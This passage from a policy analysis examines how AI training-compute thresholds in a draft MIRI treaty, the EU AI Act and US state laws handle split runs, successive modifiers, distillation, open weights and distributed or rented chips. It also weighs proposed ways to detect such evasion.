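The treaty would then compare this total, rather than the size of the latest run, with the thresholds. If a developer trains in pieces of 9 × 10^21, the second piece brings the total to 1.8 × 10^22 and triggers a report, and the 112th breaks the ban. The developer gains nothing by pausing, and nobody has to decide whether two pieces are one run. The EU already counts a model's compute cumulatively, so regulators have some practice with this.

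For this to work, developers must record which weights each run started from, how much training had already gone into them, and how much the new run added. Software can identify a file of weights by computing a short fingerprint from it. Fingerprints help honest developers prove where a model came from, but they do little to expose dishonest ones, because changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Inspectors who had both the original and altered files might notice that the parameters were still similar, but the resemblance would probably fade with further training.

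Careful drafting can resolve some of the difficulties. Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters. If both came from a base model that took 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and each then received another 10^23, adding the two parents' totals gives 10^24, exactly the banned level. That sum counts the base model twice, and the real total is 6 × 10^23. The rule should count each run in the merged model's ancestry once. A plain ancestry rule would also forbid any further training on models that passed 10^24 before the treaty existed, so they would need a separate count that started on the treaty's first day and was capped at 10^23.

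Open-weight models are a harder case. Suppose a university adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP to an old model and publishes the result, and an unconnected company then adds another 6 × 10^22. The company's model is now over the post-training limit, and the company may have had no way of knowing. Resetting the count whenever weights changed hands would solve that, but it would also let two cooperating firms avoid the limit by passing a model back and forth and training it further each time.

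An ancestry rule wouldn't cover distillation, because the student inherits none of the teacher's parameters. If drafters counted the teacher's compute too, somebody would have to decide which teachers mattered, because text written by AI is now all over the internet and almost any new language model would have dozens of them. The draft's definition also doesn't seem to cover compute that a developer spends on generating training data, since that work doesn't adjust any parameters.

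### Adding up everything in a year

Under American cash-reporting rules, a bank adds up a customer's cash deposits over one business day. A treaty could require the same for an organisation's training over, say, any twelve-month period. Inspectors would then need only records of how many chips the organisation used for training and for how long, and would not have to trace which model was built from which. Cloud companies and data centres already have most of these records.

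A limit of 10^24 FLOP in any twelve months would be a real obstacle to splitting a training run. A developer who used the full allowance each year would need more than nine years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A bank customer loses almost nothing by waiting a day or two between deposits, but nine years is a very long time in AI.

A time window would count all the training an organisation does in that period, related or not. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a 16-H100 cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. A lab that kept such a cluster busy with small, unconnected experiments would pass 10^22 FLOP in the second week of the year, and would then need American and Chinese inspectors to approve the next student project. A company that trained thirty separate models of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each would reach 1.5 × 10^24 and break the ban, although no single model came close to the limit. Drafters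 could limit the window to training on the same weights, but inspectors would then need the ancestry records after all, and the window would add only a date on which old compute stopped counting.

A window also has to belong to somebody. If it belongs to a company, two affiliates get two windows.

### Asking permission for each run

The draft already requires approval for every run above 10^22, so an alert inspector can catch a split training run without a definition of what counts as one run. After approving eleven runs of 9 × 10^22 on the same weights, for example, the inspector can refuse the twelfth. This makes approval the most flexible of the repairs, but also the only one that depends entirely on judgment.

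Applying the cap to a training run split into several depends on inspectors knowing about the earlier runs. The advance report must include code, data and a FLOP estimate, but the draft's list of required contents doesn't mention the run's starting weights or the compute already used to train them. The technical body can request any further documents, so an inspector who thought to ask could find out, but it would be safer to require this information in the report.

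Either government's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes, and apart from the list of approved techniques the article gives them few criteria. An American inspector could hold up a harmless Chinese project to win a concession on something else, or the two sides could get into the habit of approving each other's runs without much scrutiny. In the version on the book's website, a run is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but it could miss one if a developer splits a project into ninety runs and sends a report for each.

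No authority oversees training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 would subject runs of about 17 hours on 16 H100s to oversight, including those of many researchers who have no interest in superintelligence.

The better fix is probably to leave the threshold where it is and apply it to the ancestry total. A chain of small runs would then go to the inspectors at the second run, and they would have the model's history when they decided. This would still fail against a developer who lied about the history and trained at an unmonitored site, but so would every other version of the cap.

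### A cap that loosens every year

As algorithms improve, 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model from one year to the next, so a fixed cap becomes less strict even if nobody splits a training run. The discussion above does not account for this.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 would match one that needs 2.7 × 10^25 today. The estimate may be far too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a member of the same team, finds a 16- to 60-fold drop each year among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. It forecasts a drop of about 20-fold over the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

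That work measures how little compute developers need to match abilities that some model already has, which is easier than reaching new ones. It also relies on test scores, so developers who tune their models to the tests would inflate the measured gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

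Even the low figure is a problem for the draft, because the ban threshold is a hundred times the reporting threshold. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. If it falls twentyfold a year, that will take about eighteen months. After that, a developer could get the result in a week on 16 chips, without splitting the run or reporting it.

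The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as computing. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the list of approved techniques is meant to keep new algorithms out of the larger runs. If that worked, the cap would stay roughly as strict as the drafters intended. But Epoch AI thinks most of the recent gains may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, but I expect that to be far harder to police than a new algorithm, because a company can improve a collection of worked examples without publishing anything.

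Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question instead of when they train it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the MIRI team who was writing independently, tested whether this undermines MIRI's limits. On one set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP could match models trained with 10^25, but they had to produce 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models write in), compared with 111,300 for the larger models. That is about 14 times as many, although the post gives the exchange rate as roughly 25 to one. Extra thinking also stopped helping after a point, so Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds were still workable.

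The post is less reassuring about models that write training material for other models. The cost of running a standard set of tests was falling by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes it cheap to generate long, careful answers and train on them. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't tell from public data whether companies were already doing this in a loop.

If the research restrictions don't fully work, the coalition can lower its thresholds, but it would have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster at the same rate. If that limit fell threefold each year, it would go from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. If it fell twentyfold each year, that would take eleven months. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that governments could monitor those computers or should try.

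## Building on someone else's model: the EU's 10^25 line and one-third rule

A treaty that included the compute used to train a model's predecessors in its total would need exact rules about what to count. The EU has already written some for its 10^25 FLOP threshold. They work fairly well when one company does all the training, but much less well when another company continues training the model.

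Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but the Act gives only a few examples of what that includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the details. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of that summer's amendments, mentions no change to Article 51. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the guidelines are still the most detailed official account of how to count training computation.

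### What goes into the total

Drafters can list the kinds of compute that count, or they can count everything and list the exceptions. Erben and colleagues recommended the exceptions approach, under which a developer would by default count all compute that directly contributes to adjusting a deployed model's parameters, and could leave some out only under clear criteria. If the law lists what counts, a developer gains by finding a training technique that isn't listed yet, whereas under the exceptions approach a new technique counts until officials decide otherwise.

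The Commission, which drew on the same group of experts, adopted a broader version of this approach. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including some that isn't used to update the parameters.

| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly adjusts the parameters | Yes |
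| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model writes) | Yes |
| Training the weights that a developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |

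Compute used to generate discarded data also counts toward the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 is included.

The rules in the table leave a large loophole for distillation. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private training material with a teacher model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then uses another 6 × 10^24 to train a student on that material. The student's total is 7 × 10^24, well below the threshold, because the teacher's training doesn't count. If the company published the material, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24, although the student would be the same. The Commission ignores public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. It gives no reason for ignoring the teacher's training, but a company that rents access to a teacher often can't find out how much compute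 that training used.

The total is also an estimate. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith may have used anything from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. This matters less in the EU than it would under a ban, because the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. The safety duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

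### One developer, one model

To address splitting by a single developer, the Commission's guidelines define "model" broadly. A model includes its large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider or on its behalf, even after release. A provider that expects to stay under the threshold must therefore keep tracking its total compute throughout the model's life. The guidelines go further than the Act's own explanatory text, which describes only compute used before deployment.

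A developer can't stay below the threshold by training one model in three runs of 7 × 10^24 each, because the total passes 10^25 during the second run. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Hiring a contractor for the third run doesn't change this, because the contractor is working on the developer's behalf.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, points out that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to companies other than the original developer. The European Commission explains in an online FAQ that this is because companies often do a lot of extra training on a released model and market the result under a new name, and nobody has found a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. "For now", the Commission treats every version that one provider develops from the same large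 pre-training run as one model.

As a side effect, that decision gives developers some reason to keep extending an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released today if it descends from an old enough run. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer extended an old run or started a new one, since the answer can depend on technical details that companies don't publish.

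The Commission also hasn't settled how the one-model rule applies to distillation within a company. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. If a student counts as a version of its teacher, the provider has the same duties for its small models as for its large ones. If it doesn't, a company can train one regulated model and distill many unregulated ones from it.

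### The one-third rule

The Act has no test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

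The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. Training on a fixed amount of text takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore have covered small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones.

A modifier that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute must document its changes, have a copyright policy for the new data, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model already posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission says in a Q&A that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and it acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently use that much compute.

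If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute the relevant legal threshold for that total. The limit is then a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other models. Since the original must generally have used at least the threshold amount, this limit is usually lower than the one that would apply if the modifier knew the total.

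Measurement error is worse for a ratio than for a total. If both figures can be off by 30%, a modification that appears to use 30% of the original's compute may have used from 16% to 56%.

The rule also allows very large modifications to the largest models. If a model with published weights needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the amount that triggers the safety duties for a model built from scratch, and stay just under a third. The Commission would probably reply that the original provider still has to assess the model's risks. It argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee what happens when someone adds more than a third, which implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes. But this reply only works if the original provider has safety duties, and a provider whose model is below 10^25 normally has none.

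### A model just under the line

Suppose Firm A trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated Firm B trains it further with another 10^24. Under the guidelines, the compute used to produce the starting weights counts toward the new model's total. That total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 line.

If Firm A had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. But Firm B did it, so the work isn't part of A's model. Firm B used only about 11% as much compute as A, so it isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The model has passed the threshold for systemic risk, and nobody has to report it. That would still be true if B added almost 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of nearly 1.27 × 10^25.

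If B adds 4 × 10^24 instead, or 42%, the two tests work together as intended. B becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.35 × 10^25 and has the full set of duties.

The outcome also depends on what B knows. Providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from most documentation duties, and the information they have to publish in return doesn't include training compute. B could estimate the figure with a formula in the guidelines:

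training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15.8 trillion tokens takes about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But if A hasn't disclosed its token count, B may have no way to estimate that total. The limit then drops to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and B's modification is thirty times that size, so B's legal duties would depend on whether A had published its token count.

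The Commission has ways to deal with the original case. The one-third figure is only indicative, so officials could decide that pushing a model past 10^25 is by itself a significant change in systemic risk. They could also designate the model. Either would require them to notice the model and know its history. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick says it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and suggests that companies settle this in their contracts. That's sensible for companies that negotiate with each other, but someone who downloads published weights normally gets a standard licence without negotiating.

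### Nine companies in a row

The gap gets much bigger if modifications follow one another. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and nine unconnected companies then extend it in turn, each adding 30% to the total so far. Since 1.3^9 is about 10.6, the final model's total compute is just over 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the original.

| Company | Adds (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) | Share of the model it started from | Share of the last model that had a provider |
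|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.30 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.69 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 2.20 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 2.86 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| 5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.71 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.83 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 6.27 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 8.16 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| 9 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |

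The last two columns differ because the guidelines don't cover successive modifiers, and "the original model" could mean two things. If it means the model each company downloaded, every company adds 30% and none becomes a provider.

The reference point could also be the most recent model that had a provider in the legal sense. Company 1 stays under a third, so its version has no new provider, and Company 2 has to compare its compute with that of the model that started the chain. Company 2's compute is 39% of that model's, so it becomes a provider and its version becomes the new reference point. The pattern then repeats, and every second company has duties. This is a better reading, but it still misses Company 9, which matters most because it takes the model past 10^25. Company 9 adds only 30% to Company 8's version, so it has no duty to notify anyone.

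Counting the compute that earlier companies used on a model's ancestors weakens the one-third rule. It moves the model closer to the 10^25 line, but it also raises the denominator in the one-third test, so each addition lets the next company add more compute while staying below one-third.

Nine companies might not plan something like this, but all nine extensions together would cost only around $10 million at the rate MIRI's team used, about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. A single company that used nine contractors would still be responsible for the total, since they would be acting on its behalf. Responsibility is harder to assign when the nine companies have no contact with each other.

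The obvious fix is to treat whoever takes a model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP as its provider, however little they added. The guidelines already include the counting rule this would require. But a small business that used 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model with a total of 9.995 × 10^24 would then have the same safety duties as a leading AI company. The Commission could exempt additions below some minimum, but companies could then split their work to stay under it, and officials would again have to decide which companies were working together.

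### What a saved FLOP is worth

An accurate total can still be misleading, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model when developers start from a good model than when they start from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to quantify this in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (January 2025). They looked at four ways developers can make a model more capable without using more training compute, and proposed that regulators adjust for each.

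Fine-tuning comes first. By their estimate, it raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore recommended that American regulators count fine-tuning toward the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original. (The American executive order then in force was unclear about whether fine-tuning counted at all.)

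A 15% cutoff would catch every company in the chain of nine. But if each company added 14%, the model would still grow tenfold in 18 steps, so cutting the permitted fraction by about half only doubles the length of the chain.

A more serious problem is that compute may be a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos present three families of models whose fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute, and they note that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks even when it does little for general ability. The extra training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, which would put it below both the 15% cutoff and the EU's one-third threshold.

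The next adjustment is for reusing an existing model to train another. Besides distillation, this covers kickstarting and reincarnation, two reinforcement learning methods in which a new model learns with help from an already trained one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators account for a reduction in compute of up to about ten times. A new model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train could then count as up to 2 × 10^25.

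Developers can also expand a model, which means adding parameters to a trained model and training it further. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP this way. With a 20% saving, training from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model under the EU threshold. With a 76% saving, it would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model far above it. Both percentages are within the range that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend using.

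The last adjustment concerns inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is efficient usually lets a developer use about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. If the general trade-off is steady, each tenfold cut in training compute requires 10 to 32 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla's later figure for science questions, 14 times more text to match ten times more training, falls within that range.

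It's hard to see how a training cap could include inference compute. A developer finishes training once, but inference compute depends on how much reasoning each user has the model do, sometimes years later and on someone else's chips. A regulator could assume a level of use for every model, but would have to guess it.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates are rough. They drew them from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, and they call for more research to measure the savings precisely. Their work also predates most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. I would not use any of the four ranges as a conversion factor in a treaty, because they are so wide that every government could defend a number that suited it. The ranges are more useful for choosing the threshold itself. If distillation can save a factor of ten in compute, drafters who worry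 about models at 10^25 should consider a line nearer 10^24.

### How California and New York count

American state lawmakers have tried several ways of counting later training. Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a derivative of the original. Because the compute threshold was fixed, it would have equaled 30% of the original training compute for a 10^26 FLOP model, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a 10^27 FLOP model. The rule would therefore have become stricter as models grew.

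An earlier draft, from May 2024, avoided the counting problem by also covering any model reasonably expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That would have covered distilled models without anyone having to trace which model they were distilled from. It would also have replaced a compute total with a judgment about expected performance, and lawmakers removed it from the final version.

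California's SB 53, which did become law, has the same 10^26 threshold but no separate limit for fine-tuning. The total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so it covers a developer who trains in stages. But the duties fall on developers who themselves used, or plan to use, that much compute. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 30% to the compute behind someone else's model counts only what it added, and nobody in a chain of small modifiers would be covered. The definition doesn't mention distillation.

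The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. Because the test for distilled models was based on spending, nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's training to attribute to the student.

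But the duties in that version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. They would have covered a large company that distilled its own flagship model, but not a start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording is not a reliable guide for developers.

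Neither state was trying to stop anyone from training a model, so it was reasonable for their laws to miss a start-up to spare small companies the paperwork. A treaty that bans training above a certain level would have to cover start-ups too.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights are the hardest case for a treaty because the large training run is already finished. A cap on training works by stopping a run or punishing whoever carried it out. But a company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the treaty existed, or later in a country that never joined, broke no rule that applied to it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can build on that 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

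Governments can't undo this afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Those are serious powers over a company that runs its model as an online service, but they can't remove a file from thousands of private computers.

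The AI Act's duties apply to selling or supplying a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may use its model, and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats the European company as the model's provider, even if it didn't modify the model.

A treaty could borrow this by treating a company in a member state that continued training a foreign model as if it had done all the training itself. Under a cap of 10^24, the company could then do no further training on a 5 × 10^25 model. That rule would be clear, but very harsh on universities and small companies, most of whose work starts from published weights. It also wouldn't cover people who run the model without training it further.

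The draft agreement caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a compromise between banning such work and ignoring how the original model was trained. The cap leaves room for modest adaptation and is the same however the original was made. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it allows an addition of 1%, compared with 33% under the EU's rule. A stricter limit than the EU's is probably the right direction, given how much o1 gained from less than 10%, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a developer can achieve with 1%. Like the main cap, this one needs to apply to the sum of everyone's additions.

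A fixed allowance also doesn't account for newly released weights. If a country outside the treaty publishes a 10^26 model next year and a 10^27 model two years later, developers in member states can start from a stronger model each time and gain the full improvement while staying within their 10^23 allowance. Drafters could restrict the allowance to models that existed on the treaty's first day and forbid further training on any newer model that exceeds the cap. Inspectors would then have to identify the model a developer had started from, which fingerprints can't reliably show.

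Distillation doesn't require the weights. A company in a member state could pay a foreign provider for access to a strong model, collect its answers, and train a student at home within the cap. Inspectors would see an ordinary run of, say, 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a collection of text. If distillation really cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, that student could perform like a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then be up to ten times weaker than it looked as long as strong models were available anywhere. The only reliable way to close the gap would be for the countries hosting those models to join the treaty.

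## Spreading computing across sites, accounts and owners

Inspectors can add up the compute behind a model only if they know about the chips used. A developer could train on many small sites that nobody has to register, or rent chips from several cloud companies under several names, so that each record would cover only part of the job. MIRI's draft treaty has fairly detailed rules for chips that a developer owns. Rules for rented chips are mostly proposals, although one US rule took effect in November 2026.

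### When chips count as one cluster

Scher and colleagues state their 16-chip limit in H100-equivalents, each worth 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so that it applies to any make of chip. A set of chips above the limit is a "covered chip cluster". The owner keeps the chips, but each government must make sure that every such cluster in its territory is in a facility it has declared to the coalition.

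Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, connect to each other at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.

Location is the easiest criterion to check. An inspector who finds three servers with eight H100s each in one building has found a cluster, however the servers are wired. This matters because the owner could connect them the day after the visit. Oddly, two unrelated companies with ten chips each in the same rented hall also have a cluster between them. The draft doesn't say how close together the chips have to be, so a campus with a few chips in each of six buildings could count or not.

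The 25-gigabit test covers separate buildings joined by a fast line. When many chips train one model, they normally have to share their adjustments to its parameters after every step, and developers use very fast connections for this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose a speed slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Inspectors can determine a line's capacity from the equipment, even when the line is not in use.

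The "work together" test covers chips that are training one model, even if they are far apart and on slow connections. Those chips count as one cluster, however thinly the developer spreads them. But an inspector looking at twelve chips can't see whether they are part of a larger cluster. MIRI concedes that the draft already prohibited this kind of training but that the ban was hard to enforce, because the owner of one small site could deny taking part.

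Article V also covers owners who break up an existing cluster. Governments have 120 days to move all clusters into declared facilities, and they may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". The words "to evade this requirement" make this ban depend on purpose. The same sentence also forbids reassigning chips so that a cluster no longer counts as one. Inspectors may find this easier to establish than purpose, because delivery records would show that 24 chips in one building had been split into two lots of 12.

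Neither ban clearly covers a buyer who acquires chips in small lots and never puts them in one place, because there is no cluster to break up. The draft forbids networking these loose chips into a cluster or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, and it asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered making governments register every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent, but decided against it, partly because they expected few loose chips to remain once governments had catalogued the clusters.

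### A second limit, on memory

The same institute later tested how much this gap matters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that many sites below the 16-chip limit could together train a model using more compute than any existing or proposed threshold, at a higher cost than in a single data centre. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond the much smaller experiments it is based on. The largest published run of the kind it models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the amount the draft would ban.

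MIRI's main fix is to add a second threshold to the definition of a cluster. A set of chips now also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip that holds the model during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them have exactly 1,280.

The original definition measured only speed, which determines how long a site takes to do a given amount of training, and not memory, which determines how large a model the site can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. With limits on both speed and memory, a developer who uses small sites has to train a smaller model or split the model between sites, and both waste compute.

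The study estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost by roughly half. MIRI's earlier post estimated that the cost would nearly double. A rich developer could afford either increase. The number of sites is a bigger obstacle, because every extra site needs a building, a power supply and technicians, any of which could reveal the project.

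Like the old limit, the new one is applied mechanically, and it would not affect most laboratories. A workstation with four to eight chips is well below it. But memory per chip has been growing, and a laboratory with 16 chips of 144 gigabytes each, or 2,304 gigabytes in total, would have to move them to a monitored facility or cut down to eight.

The coalition could also lower the speed limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. Under their Article III, the head of the technical body could make an urgent change at once, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A lower limit would make the search harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. *The Closing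 Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that the memory limit alone might be enough and warns that smaller clusters would make tracking more intrusive.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Neither number helps against a site that inspectors don't know about. The MIRI study rated several ways of finding or hindering such sites, separately for private developers and for governments that cheat. The ratings are the study's own judgments, not based on trials.

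| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A registry makes it possible to notice missing chips. Under the draft, governments list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The coalition also tracks new chips from the factory to their first data centre, and counts a broken chip as working until someone certifies its destruction. These measures matter more for spread-out training than for ordinary training, because spreading the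 work wastes compute and so requires more chips.

Future chips could report where they are. A server at a known location would send a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Requests from several servers would narrow down its location. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning sign. But chips on sale today can't do this, and engineers can't add it to most of those already in use, so the registry would depend on paperwork for years.

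Whistleblowers could help immediately, without any new hardware. A single team in a secure building can train a model in a conventional data centre, but a project with hundreds of sites needs installers, technicians and buyers, any of whom could report it. The study suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar scheme for chip export violations. Whistleblowing is rated low against governments because one country's reward scheme will probably not reach engineers working on another country's secret project.

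Short-notice inspections, or challenge inspections, let one side visit a suspicious site before the other can clear it out. They have long been used in nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia. Evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others, but those sites might keep working without it, so the study advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time. Under the draft's Article III, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either of its first two members might be able to block an inspection in its own country.

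Investigators can also trace a project's spending. A project large enough to worry about would need millions to billions of dollars' worth of chips, plus buildings and staff, and a private company leaves records of its orders, loans and power contracts. The study compares this to the way banks detect structured deposits. Tracing spending would be much less useful against a government that buys through its own ministries. The study accepts that no single measure would stop a determined state, and bases its case on combining measures.

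Sources disagree on whether to monitor internet traffic. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though it acknowledges that competent opponents might evade them. The MIRI study does not recommend this, because most traffic is encrypted and a capable developer could make the rest look ordinary. It also rejects capping everyone's connection speed, because this would be an extreme burden on people who have nothing to do with AI.

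*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position, and warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. For now the argument goes too far, because large models still need specialised chips that only a few companies make, and a registry can track those chips without covering other computers.

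### Adding up rented chips

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already keep records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for these companies to notice when a customer has split one large training job into several.

Cloud companies measure the chip-hours they bill for, traffic between machines, data entering and leaving the data centre, and electricity use, and some also record how busy each chip is. They don't collect customers' code or training data. Seferis and Fist want to rely on these records alone, so that customers' work stays private.

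The method starts by sorting jobs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the company compares three quantities with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two is "potentially training". The company sets aside only jobs below all three. A customer trying to disguise a training job can add fake activity but can't remove the operations the job needs, so the disguise raises the figures.

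For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a sorting threshold of 10^24 where the legal threshold is 10^26, so that pieces of a large run still enter the count. To make evasion too slow to be worthwhile, they would set the rate threshold low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a leading model. They assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months and that a model three years late is no longer at the frontier.

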